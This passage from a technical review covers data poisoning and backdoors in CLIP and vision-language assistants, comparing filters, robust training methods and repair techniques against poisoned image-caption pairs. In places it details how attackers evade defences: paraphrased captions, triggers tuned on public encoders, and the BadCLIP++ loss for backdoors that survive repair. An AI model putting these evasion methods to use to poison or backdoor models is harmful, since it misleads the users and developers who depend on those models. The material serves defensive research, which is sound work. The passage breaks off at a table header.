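The useful test that needs the least compute would extend the one from 2021 by putting 300 patched images in Conceptual Captions and adding clean pairs until the dataset reaches 12 million. The poison rate would then be 0.0025%, the same as for 75 images in 3 million pairs, where the backdoor had weakened. If the attack stays strong, a threshold in the poison rate can't explain the earlier results. If it weakens by about as much, that would be the first clear support for the share hypothesis on CLIP. Carlini and Terzis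 needed about 100 GPU-hours per model for 3 million pairs, so eight models at 12 million would take roughly 3,200 GPU-hours.

Researchers would have to keep the model, batch size and number of epochs the same, and they should measure both the z-score and how often the model gives the attacker's label. Repeating the test at 100 million pairs or more would show whether a backdoor that survives at 12 million fades with more data.

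Testing whether poison competes only with clean pairs about the same concept requires an attack without a trigger. One set of models would get more clean dog pairs, with the total size and the number of poisoned pairs held fixed. Another set would get more clean pairs about everything except dogs. If only the extra dog pairs weaken the attack, the same-concept explanation is right. Repeating both tests with a larger encoder would show how much a bigger model offsets the dilution.

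## Can poisoned pairs be found before training?

A developer who can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison can try to remove the poisoned pairs before training. This takes a filter that examines the pairs themselves, because content hashes only show whether a file has changed. The filter has to work even when the developer doesn't know the trigger, the target or whether anyone has attacked the dataset.

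### What ordinary curation removes

Curators of web data commonly remove duplicates and drop pairs whose image and text have low CLIP similarity. These steps were designed to clear out waste, such as a stock photo that appears a thousand times or a caption that is only a file name, not to stop an attacker. Removing exact duplicates defeats only the crudest attack on a single photo, and it does not stop a patch backdoor, which contains no duplicates.

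The similarity filter does better, because a dirty-label pair usually gets a low score. In tests by *TraceGuard*, such a filter found 97.4% of the poisoned pairs in a patch backdoor and discarded 4.6% of the clean ones. But it found none of the poisoned pairs in Shadowcast or MP-Nav, and only 36.5% on average across 19 attacks. An attacker can also compute the score with CLIP's public weights and upload only the pairs that pass.

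Even false captions don't always stand out, because many honest web captions describe their pictures badly. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the similarity score on nine backdoor attacks. Catching every poisoned pair would have meant discarding 29% to 65% of the clean data, depending on the attack.

The AUC, a common summary measure, can be high even when some poisoned pairs are hard to detect. It is the probability that a random poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the patch backdoor, the similarity score had an AUC of 0.996, yet catching every poisoned pair meant discarding 34% of the clean ones. A few poisoned pairs with ordinary scores barely lower the AUC, but they may be enough for the attack to work.

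### Images with distant neighbours

Huang and colleagues, who found the birthday-cake backdoor, look for images that are isolated in embedding space. They first train a CLIP model on the unfiltered, poisoned data. Then, for each image, they draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measure how far the image's embedding is from its 16th nearest neighbour among the batch's images and captions. Backdoored images tend to be much further from their neighbours than clean images are.

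Patched images cluster together, but at a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.2 of them on average. A patched image's nearest neighbours in the batch are therefore almost always clean, and they are far away because training has moved the patched image into a region of its own.

Distance alone would also flag clean images of unusual subjects, so the researchers compare each image with its neighbours, using a score called the simplified local outlier factor:

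$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here d_k(q) is the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours. If a patched image is 0.9 from its 16th neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 from its own 16th neighbour, the score is 1.5. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A variant called DAO raises each ratio to a power that reflects how many dimensions the data fills locally. With a power of 5, the 1.5 becomes 7.6. The original score and DAO performed almost identically on a ResNet-50.

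The table shows how many clean pairs SLOF flagged when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. Poison rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%.

| Attack | Clean pairs flagged, ResNet-50 | Clean pairs flagged, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.25% | 22.9% |
| Blended image | 0.03% | 62.7% |
| Warping | 0.30% | 22.1% |
| Clean-label patch | 11.2% | 79.1% |
| One photo, no trigger | 0.06% | 5.7% |

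The filter works much better with a ResNet-50, so Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with that encoder and then training any other model on the result. Even then, the clean-label patch is the hardest to find, probably because its true caption keeps the image closer to ordinary pictures of the same thing.

Discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining cut the success rate of the patch backdoor from 100% to zero and that of the clean-label version from 95% to zero. A photo-filter trigger still worked 9.6% of the time, and a mixture of three triggers with different targets worked 15% of the time.

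The paper's best-known claim is that four high-end GPUs can clean a dataset of millions of pairs in 15 minutes. That run covered 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, and the 15 minutes exclude training the model that supplies the embeddings, which took about 100 GPU-hours. For Conceptual 12M, the paper's largest test of this kind, training took about 400 GPU-hours. At that rate, a developer with 400 million pairs would need roughly 13,000 GPU-hours of training before filtering could start.

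Huang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by adding the outlier score to the training loss, so that the model would learn to make poisoned images look less isolated, but detection improved slightly. However, an attacker who can change the loss controls training and has no need to get past a data filter. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who can choose only images and captions.

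Other teams have reported worse results for this detector. *TraceGuard* found only 4.8% of the patched pairs with a baseline called Detect-CLIP, which appears to be the same method. The patch would have had little effect on the embeddings if they came from a clean public model, which could explain the gap. Chen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.929 for DAO, but some of their figures are inconsistent. For the blended trigger, they say DAO caught every poisoned pair while flagging 3.3% of clean ones, which implies an AUC of at least 0.967, but they report 0.845.

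### Asking another model

Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC), a 2024 method by Zhu and colleagues, uses a vision-language assistant to look for captions that don't fit their images. The assistant should easily detect a photo of a bus captioned as a fruit stall.

In *TraceGuard*'s tests, VDC found 98.4% of the poisoned pairs in the patch backdoor but also flagged 31% of the clean pairs. Across all 19 attacks, it found 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and flagged 23% of the clean pairs. It found 14% of Shadowcast's pairs, whose texts match what the photos show, and none of MP-Nav's. *TraceGuard* presents a competing filter, so its tests may not show VDC at its best.

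### A filter with a stated error limit

CASCADE, Chen and colleagues' filter, works in two stages and needs only public models. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a score into a decision with a known limit on one kind of error.

In the first stage, a small captioning network takes an image's embedding and predicts the embedding of a fitting caption. The filter then computes a gap:

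$$\Delta=\left|\cos(x,\hat t)-\cos(x,t)\right|$$

x is the image's embedding, t is the embedding of its actual caption, and t̂ is the predicted one. Suppose the predicted caption for a bus photo has a similarity of 0.30 to the image. An honest caption at 0.27 gives a gap of 0.03, while a caption about bananas at 0.12 gives 0.18. Comparing the two similarities allows for images that match no caption closely. Pairs with clearly small gaps pass as clean, and the 100 pairs with the largest gaps become a reference set. In tests on eight attacks, 92% to 98% of this set was poisoned.

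The second stage judges the undecided pairs by their captions. Captions in a backdoor attack usually name the same target, so they resemble one another. For each caption, the filter computes α, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the reference captions, and then a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{1+100}$$

The α_i are the same scores for the 100 reference captions, each compared with the other 99. If 40 of them are at least as large as the new caption's α, then p is 41/101, or 0.41, which is above the cutoff of 0.05, so the filter treats the pair as poisoned. If none are, p is about 0.01 and the pair passes. With this cutoff, a poisoned pair has at most a 5% chance of passing this stage.

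That limit depends on the reference captions and the tested caption being random draws from the same set of poison, but the filter picks the 100 most conspicuous pairs as references. Chen and colleagues call the assumption idealised and rely on the reference set being mostly poisoned. An attacker might break the assumption by writing some captions that are easy to catch and others that look different. Even a valid 5% limit can let too much poison through. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of Conceptual Captions, about 16,500 of 3.3 million pairs. Five per cent of that is 825 pairs, more than the 300 patched images Carlini and Terzis used to plant a backdoor.

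In practice, the filter did better than the limit suggests. To catch every poisoned pair, it had to flag an average of 5.8% of the clean data, ranging from 3.2% to 15.4% across the nine attacks. The average attack success rate was 0.12% for models trained on the data the filter kept, compared with 80.4% without a defence. Detection took 12 minutes.

Chen and colleagues also attacked the filter using only poisoned data. They optimised a faint trigger so that public CLIP encoders would place the triggered images close to captions about the target, then replaced the repetitive captions with paraphrases or freely written descriptions. The share of clean data that the filter had to flag to catch every poisoned pair rose to at most 11.4%. Filtering reduced the attacks' success rate from 79–90% to 8.5–11.0%. This is better evidence of robustness than Huang and colleagues' test, although the same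 people designed the attacks and the defence.

### Combining several rankings

*TraceGuard* (September 2026) argues that filters shouldn't evaluate each pair alone. A small group of poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they must have something in common. An attacker who removes the common element should also weaken the attack.

Their filter looks for it with six measurements, using frozen CLIP encoders and without training the victim's model. The first finds an example's ten nearest images and checks how well its text agrees with theirs:

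$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\langle e(y_i),e(y_j)\rangle$$

N(i) is the set of k nearest images, y_i is the example's text, and e turns a text into an embedding. A patched photo of a bus has other photos of buses as neighbours, so a caption about bananas gets a low score. The second measurement compares the images paired with the nearest texts. Two more measure how much the image's neighbourhood and the text's differ. The last two look for phrases that recur across the dataset, and for phrases whose removal makes a text fit its neighbours better.

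The filter combines these into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It then chooses to remove the share p of the dataset that maximises p(c − 2), where c is the average count inside the removed group minus the average outside it. For example, if the top 5% of examples average 3.5 and the rest 0.34, then c is about 3.2 and the result is 0.06. If the top 20% average 1.9 and the rest 0.15, then c is 1.75 and the result is negative, so the filter chooses 5% over 20%. Finally, it adjusts the group using rare phrases that its members share or a sharp drop in the scores.

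Across the 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It always removed at least 90% of the poison, but for one attack it also removed 16.2% of the clean data. After training on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks had a success rate of 1% or less.

A high detection rate didn't always stop the attack. The filter found 91.3% of the poisoned pairs from ToxicTextCLIP, Yao and colleagues' attack with improved captions, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing all the poisoned pairs cut the success rate to 1.6%, but removing only the detected ones left it at 79.0%, so the few that remained were enough for the attack to work.

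Attackers who knew how the filter worked had mixed success. Changing the images and varying the wording in BadCLIP++, which uses an optimised image trigger, cut detection to 1%, but the attack's success rate even without a defence fell from 87.4% to 8.1%. This fits the argument that hiding the common element weakens the attack. But for a backdoor triggered by ordinary words, using two alternative wordings cut detection to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

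The filter also has two weaknesses that matter for web data. It missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four poison rates tested below 5%. It removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets, and 20% in a clean dataset mixed from several sources, so removed data isn't evidence of an attack.

### How large were the tests?

| Filter | Largest dataset | Poisoned pairs caught | Clean pairs flagged | Attacker who knows the filter |
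|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outliers (Huang and colleagues) | Conceptual 12M | 95%, fixed in advance | 0.03–11.2% with ResNet-50 | Tested only with control of training |
| VDC, as run by *TraceGuard* | Same datasets as *TraceGuard* | 0–99.2% | 7.8–65.5% | No result |
| CASCADE (Chen and colleagues) | Conceptual Captions, about 3.3 million | 100%, fixed in advance | 3.2–15.4% | Flags up to 11.4% of clean pairs |
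| *TraceGuard* | About 600,000, for timing | 90–100% | 0–16.2% | Catches as little as 1% |

The largest of these datasets is about 3% of the size of LAION-400M. The filters' percentages also come from tests with different attacks and poison rates, so they can't be used to rank the filters.

### A thousand pairs among 400 million

Suppose a dataset has 400 million pairs, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 990 poisoned pairs and about 4 million clean ones, so only about one flagged pair in 4,000 is poisoned. Checking every flagged pair by hand, at five seconds each, would take about 5,600 hours. For half of the flagged pairs to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean pair in 400,000. At *TraceGuard*'s average false positive rate of 5.4%, it would wrongly flag about 21.6 million.

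A developer who only wants a safe model, though, can discard all 4 million flagged pairs without checking them. Those pairs make up 1% of the data, and many may be useless for training anyway. When Huang and colleagues discarded 10% of a dataset with a patch backdoor, average accuracy on seven image-classification tests rose from 21.7% to 22.1%. The images their filter ranked as most unusual included placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

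These models were weak, and a filter for isolated images may discard rare subjects first, causing losses that average accuracy can hide. *TraceGuard* also warns that uneven removal could change the mix of sources in the remaining data. Still, if discarding 1% of the data does little harm, the share of poison that gets through matters more than the number of false alarms.

In this example, catching 99% of the poisoned pairs leaves ten. An attacker who needs 300 to survive would have to plant 30,000, a hundred times as many. If the filter catches 90%, the attacker has to plant only ten times as many, and at the 12.7% that *TraceGuard* caught after its attackers varied their wording, about 1.15 times as many. The relevant detection rate is therefore the one against an attacker who has studied the filter, which an average over published attacks doesn't measure.

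### Few samples and true captions

There is little evidence that these filters work against attacks that use only a handful of pairs. Huang and colleagues' test without a trigger used a poison rate of 0.01%, or about 230 pairs, all with the same photo, so its near-perfect score comes from a single image. Their method might also work for three copies, since an image can look isolated on its own, but they didn't test this. Chen and colleagues' lowest poison rate was 0.3%, or about 10,000 pairs. Their reference set of 100 would be mostly clean if an attacker planted only 35 pairs.

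True captions also make poisoned pairs harder to find. Huang and colleagues' filter detected the clean-label patch with an AUC of 0.971 on the smaller dataset, but 0.897 on Conceptual 12M. For photos altered to mislead an encoder, the results depend on the attack. *TraceGuard* reports finding every Shadowcast pair while discarding 7.4% of the clean data, but when Jian and Yang tried CLIP-based filters on photos they had altered, the filters did little or no better than random removal. *TraceGuard* tested 19 attacks, but not Jian and Yang's.

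A detector built for one known tool can do much better, as LightShed did with Nightshade, but the defender has no examples to study if the attacker keeps the method private. Huang and colleagues suggest combining their filter with robust training, which is meant to keep a model from learning whatever poison remains.

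## Can training be made resistant to poisoned pairs?

A filter that misses a few poisoned pairs may leave enough to plant a backdoor. Some researchers therefore accept that the data contains poisoned pairs and change the training so that the model learns as little as possible from them. Ordinary CLIP training pulls every image towards its own caption, even when the caption is wrong, and most of these methods loosen that rule.

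### Borrowing a caption from another image

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, a training method that keeps a pool of recent captions, about 20,000 for a dataset of a million pairs. In every third epoch, it ignores each image's own caption and trains the model to match the image with the most similar caption in the pool. A dog photo with a false caption about basketball would usually get a caption about a dog, or at least not one about basketball. In the other epochs, the model trains on the original pairs, with the images randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured and some caption words swapped or dropped.

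The method depends on timing. Early in training, clean pairs draw together quickly because many similar pairs push the model in the same direction, while poisoned pairs do so slowly. Once the model has learned the poisoned association, the photo's nearest caption may well be about basketball, and the matching step would then reinforce the error. The researchers stopped after 24 epochs, partly because longer training makes a model easier to poison.

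The RoCLIP experiments used a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. Sixteen target photos each received 50 false captions, making 800 poisoned pairs, or 0.08% of the data. The paper's figure of 0.005% counts the captions of only one photo. A model trained the ordinary way misread 15 of the 16 photos as the attacker intended, while a model trained with RoCLIP misread two. RoCLIP also cut the success rate of a patch backdoor planted with 150 images (0.015% of the data) from 78% to zero.

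Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. The accuracy of a linear probe on the image encoder improved, but the random cropping and rewording explain that gain. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, cropping and rewording without the caption pool cut the success rate of the single-photo attack from 75% to 12.5% and that of the backdoor from 42.3% to 0.3%. This version also had the best probe accuracy of any tested. In that test, these simple changes, which a developer might make anyway, prevented most of the successful attacks, and the pool removed the remainder but lowered accuracy somewhat.

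Against heavier poisoning, RoCLIP has to use borrowed captions every second epoch, which lowers the model's accuracy. When the same researchers later trained a model this way on all 3 million pairs, its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 5.8%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary training.

### Sorting the pairs during training

That loss led Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) to develop SafeCLIP, described in *Better Safe than Sorry*. SafeCLIP keeps each image with its own caption but selects, in each epoch, which pairs are used to train the model to link images with captions.

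It starts with five epochs in which images learn only from images and captions only from captions. For an image or caption i, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\langle NN(z_i),\,z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle NN(z_i),\,z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau}}$$

Here z_i is an example's embedding, z_i⁺ is the embedding of a randomly altered copy, and τ is a constant that sharpens the probabilities. NN(z_i) is the embedding closest to z_i in a pool of other examples. The formula resembles CLIP's own loss, but it never compares an image with a caption, so a false caption can't change an image's embedding. Dog photos end up near other dog photos, and basketball captions near other basketball captions. Using a neighbour instead of the example itself keeps copies of one poisoned photo, or images that share a patch, from forming a tight, separate group. Without the neighbours, the single-photo attack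 succeeded on 12.5% to 25% of its targets, depending on the dataset.

This stage does not train the two encoders to agree with each other, so SafeCLIP next runs one epoch of the normal CLIP loss at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. That is enough to align large groups, such as dog photos with dog captions, but too little for the model to fit individual unusual pairs. With one slow epoch, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up among those SafeCLIP treated as safe, compared with 12.3% with none and 6.8% with two.

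SafeCLIP then measures the similarity of every image to its caption and fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores. A pair counts as safe if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the curve with the higher average score; otherwise it counts as risky. In a test with a million pairs, about 500 of them poisoned (0.05%), the safe set contained 11.4% of the data and, based on the reported rate, less than one poisoned pair on average.

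For the rest of training, safe pairs get the normal CLIP loss, with random changes to images and captions. Risky pairs get only the image-to-image and caption-to-caption losses, so the model still learns something from them. After each epoch, SafeCLIP scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data. A poisoned pair that enters the safe set can drop out at the next scoring.

In training on 3 million pairs, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of the single-photo attack from 93.8% to zero, and the success rates of four kinds of backdoor from between 58% and 100% to at most 0.3%. Accuracy barely changed. But at a poison rate of 0.5%, the method could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones after the warm-up.

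### Comparing parts of the picture with words

CLIP sums up an image in one embedding, which can hide a mismatch in one corner. OTCCLIP, from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, borrows captions from a pool as RoCLIP does, but it chooses them by comparing regions of the image with individual words. Leaving out a smoothing term, the mismatch between an image and a caption is

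$$M=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv})$$

S_uv is the similarity between region u and word v. T sets how much of each region to assign to each word, with every region and every word fully assigned. M is the average distance between regions and words, weighted by T. Suppose an image has two regions, a dog and some grass, and a caption has the words "dog" and "grass". The two correct pairs have distances of 0.2 and 0.1, and each carries half the weight, so M is 0.15. If both regions are at a distance of 0.8 from both "basketball" and "hoop", M is 0.8 for any assignment. OTCCLIP picks the caption with the lowest M and adds loss terms that align regions with words.

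Zhang, Gao and colleagues report that, on a million training pairs, attacks that succeeded against ordinary CLIP 71% to 99% of the time succeeded at most 0.3% of the time with their training method. They state their poison rates inconsistently, as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% to 5% in others. Their accuracy comparison is also unreliable. Its figures for ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those in RoCLIP's paper, and several of its SafeCLIP figures match those in SafeCLIP's paper, so it seems to compare models trained for 24, 48 and 32 epochs.

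Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, bring in outside knowledge. A language model reads each caption and lists 25 visual features that such a picture might show, such as paws or fur for a dog, and the method keeps the five that fit the image best. Training then aligns regions of the image with these features and penalises attention to regions that match none of them, which should include a pasted patch. Pairs whose images fit their features badly also count for less in the CLIP loss:

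$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\lambda_i L_i$$

L_i is the contrastive term for pair i, and λ_i is the score of the best match between its image and the listed features. If a dog photo is captioned as a boat, the listed features are things like a hull and a sail. None of them appear in the photo, so the pair loses most of its weight.

For three of the four methods in the table, clean accuracy is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. For Semantic Shield, it is the share of searches that found a correct caption in the top ten. Semantic Shield's attack figures also come from searches, and its counts assume the usual roughly 600,000 COCO pairs.

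| Method | Largest test | Poisoned pairs | Attack without a trigger | Patch backdoor | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 1 million pairs | 800 (0.08%) without a trigger, 150 (0.015%) with a patch | 93.8% → 12.5% | 78% → 0% | 9.6% → 6.6% |
| SafeCLIP | 3 million pairs | 1,500 (0.05%) for each attack | 93.8% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 19.4% → 18.2% |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million pairs | 5,000 (0.5%) for each attack, by its fuller description | 93.8% → 0% | 93.3% → 0% | 9.6% → 10.5% |
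| Semantic Shield | COCO | 1,420 (0.24%) without a trigger, 60 (0.01%) with a patch | 18.0% → 0.04% | 90.7% → 0.9% | 81.6% → 79.5% |

Semantic Shield lost more accuracy in some other tests. On Flickr30k, a smaller captioned dataset, the share of successful caption searches fell from 68.1% to 62.1% when the attacker had mislabelled two classes.

### Could a developer afford this for a billion pairs?

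The added computing looks affordable for a company that trains models on a billion pairs, even if it triples the total. Carlini and Terzis report about 100 GPU-hours for 30 epochs on 3 million pairs. At that rate, ten epochs on a billion pairs with the same small encoder would take roughly 11,000 GPU-hours. RoCLIP takes about 6% longer than ordinary training, which would add some 700 hours. In Zhang, Gao and colleagues' timings, an epoch of OTCCLIP took about one and a half times as long as one of RoCLIP, and an epoch of SafeCLIP three times as long. They attribute SafeCLIP's slowness to the altered copies it makes of the risky pairs, which are about three-quarters of the data. The SafeCLIP paper puts the increase over the whole run at only 30%.

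The schedule is the bigger obstacle, because these methods assume many passes over the data. In a ten-epoch run, SafeCLIP's warm-up would add the equivalent of six epochs. If the safe set began at 18% of the data, as it did with 3 million pairs, and grew by one percentage point an epoch, it would hold only about 28% of the pairs at the end. Apart from the slow warm-up epoch, the model would never train on most pairs with the CLIP loss. A developer could enlarge the safe set faster, but that would raise the risk of letting in poisoned pairs.

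RoCLIP's pool has a similar problem. At 2% of a billion pairs, it would hold 20 million captions. With 1,024 numbers per embedding, comparing one image with all of them takes about 20 billion multiplications, more than a ResNet-50 needs to encode the image. A small fixed pool defended just as well in the published tests, but a few thousand captions will often include none that fits a photo of a rare beetle. Semantic Shield would need a language model to write 25 billion features before training began.

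None of these experiments shows how much poison would get through at that size. In SafeCLIP's test on 3 million pairs, about three of the 1,500 poisoned pairs entered the first safe set, or one in 460. If that share held, an attacker who needed 300 patched images in the safe set would have to plant about 140,000. That is much more work but not impossible, and more pairs enter the safe set in later epochs.

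### Attackers who know the training method

Training from scratch gives the defender one advantage over filtering with public encoders. The victim's encoder doesn't exist when the attacker makes a poisoned pair, so the attacker has to test the pair on a substitute and guess whether it will work.

The adaptive tests so far are mild, and the people who built each defence also designed the attacks on it. RoCLIP's designers chose pairs of similar classes, such as cat and dog, so that a borrowed caption might support the false label, and they report that the defence held with 15 poisoned pairs. SafeCLIP's designers put a trigger on images with true captions to target the training stage that compares images with other images. The attack failed, with 94.5% of these images landing in the risky set. They dismissed a second attack by argument, without running it. Neither attack was designed to directly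 raise the similarity score that SafeCLIP uses to sort pairs, which is the obvious target.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues attacked the matching score directly, tuning a patch for 100 steps to lower the mismatch between patched images and their false captions. The attack scored zero on both datasets, but they don't report how well the tuned patch worked on an undefended model, and a weak attack would also score zero. Ishmam and Thomas report no adaptive test, though they concede that an attacker could use the caption to attack the language model that lists the features. A simpler attack would be to mislabel dogs as wolves instead of boats, since dogs and wolves share most of their features.

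Outside tests have been less kind. Most of Yao and colleagues' single-photo attacks survived RoCLIP, and SafeCLIP weakened their word trigger without disabling it.

### Fine-tuning an assistant on untrusted examples

These methods don't carry over to vision-language assistants. A borrowed caption can still describe a photo, but a borrowed answer responds to a different question, and an answer like "yes" has no useful similarity to any image. However, instruction sets are small enough for developers to train on twice.

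Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, use that freedom in a method called BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"). They have in mind a company that fine-tunes its model on whatever data a customer uploads. BYE first fine-tunes the assistant on the suspect data, backdoor and all. It then shows the assistant each training example again and records how the first word of the answer spreads its attention over the image, which LLaVA-1.5 divides into 576 tokens. On a clean image, the attention covers several relevant areas. On a patched one, it collapses onto the patch in certain layers. Entropy measures the difference:

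$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{576}A_t\log A_t$$

A_t is the share of attention on image token t. If the attention were even, H would be log 576, or 6.36. If 90% of it fell on one token and the rest were spread evenly, H would be about 0.96.

Not every layer reacts to the trigger, so BYE selects layers where the examples' entropies form two groups. It fits two bell curves per layer and scores the layer by dividing the distance between their centres by their combined spread. With centres at 5.5 and 3.5 and spreads of 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 2/√(0.3² + 0.4²), or 4. BYE averages each example's entropy over the layers that score above a threshold, splits the examples into two groups again, discards the low-entropy group, and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest. It needs no clean reference data. Rong and colleagues report near-zero attack success and maintained performance on clean tasks.

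The signal comes from a trigger that sits in one place. An attacker who knows this could use a trigger that covers the whole picture, such as the faint noise in *Phantasia* or the altered frequencies in *FreqDoor*, so that attention doesn't collapse onto one spot. Shadowcast has no trigger. Clean examples could also be affected, because a question about the number on a bus should focus the model's attention on one small area.

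Other work constrains the fine-tuning and keeps all the data. *TraceGuard* cites a 2025 method by Xun and colleagues that protects instruction tuning through regularisation, meaning extra terms in the loss that limit what the model can learn. Such limits may be strong enough to block a backdoor. In VLOOD, the loss term that tied the model's clean answers to the original model's erased the backdoor when used alone. A defender could try the same term but wouldn't know which images were clean. Applying it to every example would also limit how well the model learns the new skills the customer is paying for.

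## Can a backdoored model be detected and repaired?

Many developers download a finished model, so they can't filter its training data or change how it was trained. They can still fine-tune the model to erase a possible backdoor, search the weights for signs of one, or screen the images that users submit. The defences below have different requirements, such as clean data or full access to the weights, but none requires the defender to know the trigger or the target class in advance.

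### Erasing a backdoor with clean pairs

The obvious repair, further training on clean captioned images, can leave a backdoor almost intact. Bansal and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned with a patch and a banana caption, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs with CLIP's ordinary loss. The patch still produced the label "banana" 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% before fine-tuning. This fits the earlier argument that clean data does little to remove a response to a trigger it never contains.

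Their repair method, CleanCLIP, adds a second loss. Like the one in SafeCLIP's first stage, it compares images only with images and captions only with captions:

$$L_{SS}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_j\cdot\tilde x_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot\tilde x_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{y_j\cdot\tilde y_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{y_j\cdot\tilde y_k/\tau}}\right)$$

Here x_j is the embedding of image j, and x̃_j is the embedding of a randomly distorted or recoloured copy. Similarly, y_j and ỹ_j are the embeddings of caption j and a reworded version, and τ controls how sharp the probabilities are. The full objective is a weighted sum of this loss and CLIP's own.

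A patch backdoor is a shortcut from an image feature to a caption. A loss that keeps each image close to its own altered copy and away from other images forces the encoder to represent what the picture shows, without relying on captions. This loss can't penalise the shortcut directly, but it probably changes the image features enough to overwrite it.

The experiments fit that explanation. With the second loss alone, the attack success rate fell to 0.9%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos also fell, from 19.1% to 13.1%, because the model became worse at matching images with text. With both losses, the attack success rate was 10.5% and accuracy was 18.1%. The average similarity between a photo and its triggered copy rose from 0.19 to about 0.72, close to the clean model's 0.8. When both losses were used during the original training on poisoned data, the patch backdoor still succeeded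 90.7% of the time, presumably because the model kept learning the shortcut from the false captions.

The repair needs plenty of clean data. The patch still worked 53.0% of the time after repair with 10,000 clean pairs, and 50.3% with 50,000. Blended and warping triggers were much easier to remove, and with 10,000 pairs both worked less than 6% of the time. The source of the pairs also mattered. With 100,000 pairs from COCO, the patch still worked 29.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the same number from SBU Captions, another captioned collection. Accuracy fell by about four points with either source.

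Those pairs also have to be clean. If a developer drew 100,000 pairs at random from the poisoned dataset in this experiment, about 50 would contain the patch and a false caption.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the repair on a more useful model, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. They first backdoored it by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, which gave an attack success rate of 94.6%. Repairing the model with CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs cut the success rate to 17%. Accuracy fell from 59.6% in the original model to 58.4% after poisoning and 57.0% after the repair. An attacker who can try several images can still use a backdoor that works 17% of the time.

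Fine-tuning the image encoder on labelled images removes the backdoor almost completely, but it turns CLIP into a classifier for a fixed list of classes.

### Triggers built to survive the repair

An ordinary patch has no connection with bananas until the poisoned pairs create one. BadCLIP, an attack from 2024, chooses the patch more carefully. The attacker takes a clean public CLIP model and adjusts the patch until pictures that carry it already have embeddings close to those of banana captions and banana photos. The poisoned training then has to change the model very little. Clean fine-tuning probably doesn't undo the change because the clean pairs include real bananas, which reinforce the same part of the embedding space. (Another attack, also called BadCLIP, plants its backdoor in prompts that a developer trains on top of a frozen CLIP model, and leaves the encoders alone.)

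*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to the first BadCLIP that aims to be harder to notice and to remove. It inserts a phrase about the target at a random point in the true caption, whereas most earlier attacks replace the whole caption, which a filter can detect. Its trigger looks like a small QR code, covers about 0.5% of the image and appears at a random position.

Keeping the true caption weakens the attack. When the researchers used mixed captions with the original BadCLIP, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 63.2%, and CleanCLIP then cut it to 24.0%. To recover the lost strength, the attacker poisons the pairs whose mixed captions are, on average, closest to descriptions of the target. The attacker also tunes the trigger with this loss:

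$$L=\lambda_1\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2+\lambda_2\max\left(\lVert\bar v-\bar v^{*}\rVert^2-\epsilon,\,0\right)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\cos(v_i,t_i)$$

v_i is the embedding of picture i with the trigger, v̄ is the average of these embeddings, v̄* is the average embedding of real photos of the target, and t_i is the embedding of a caption about the target. The first term gathers the triggered pictures into a tight cluster. The second moves the cluster to within a distance set by ε of the real banana photos, and the third draws it towards banana captions.

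An attacker who also controls training can add two more loss terms, one that keeps each poisoned image close to its caption and one that penalises changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary performance.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after repair. Each model was OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, fine-tuned on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. CleanerCLIP is a 2024 successor to CleanCLIP that also trains on captions with altered details.

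| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
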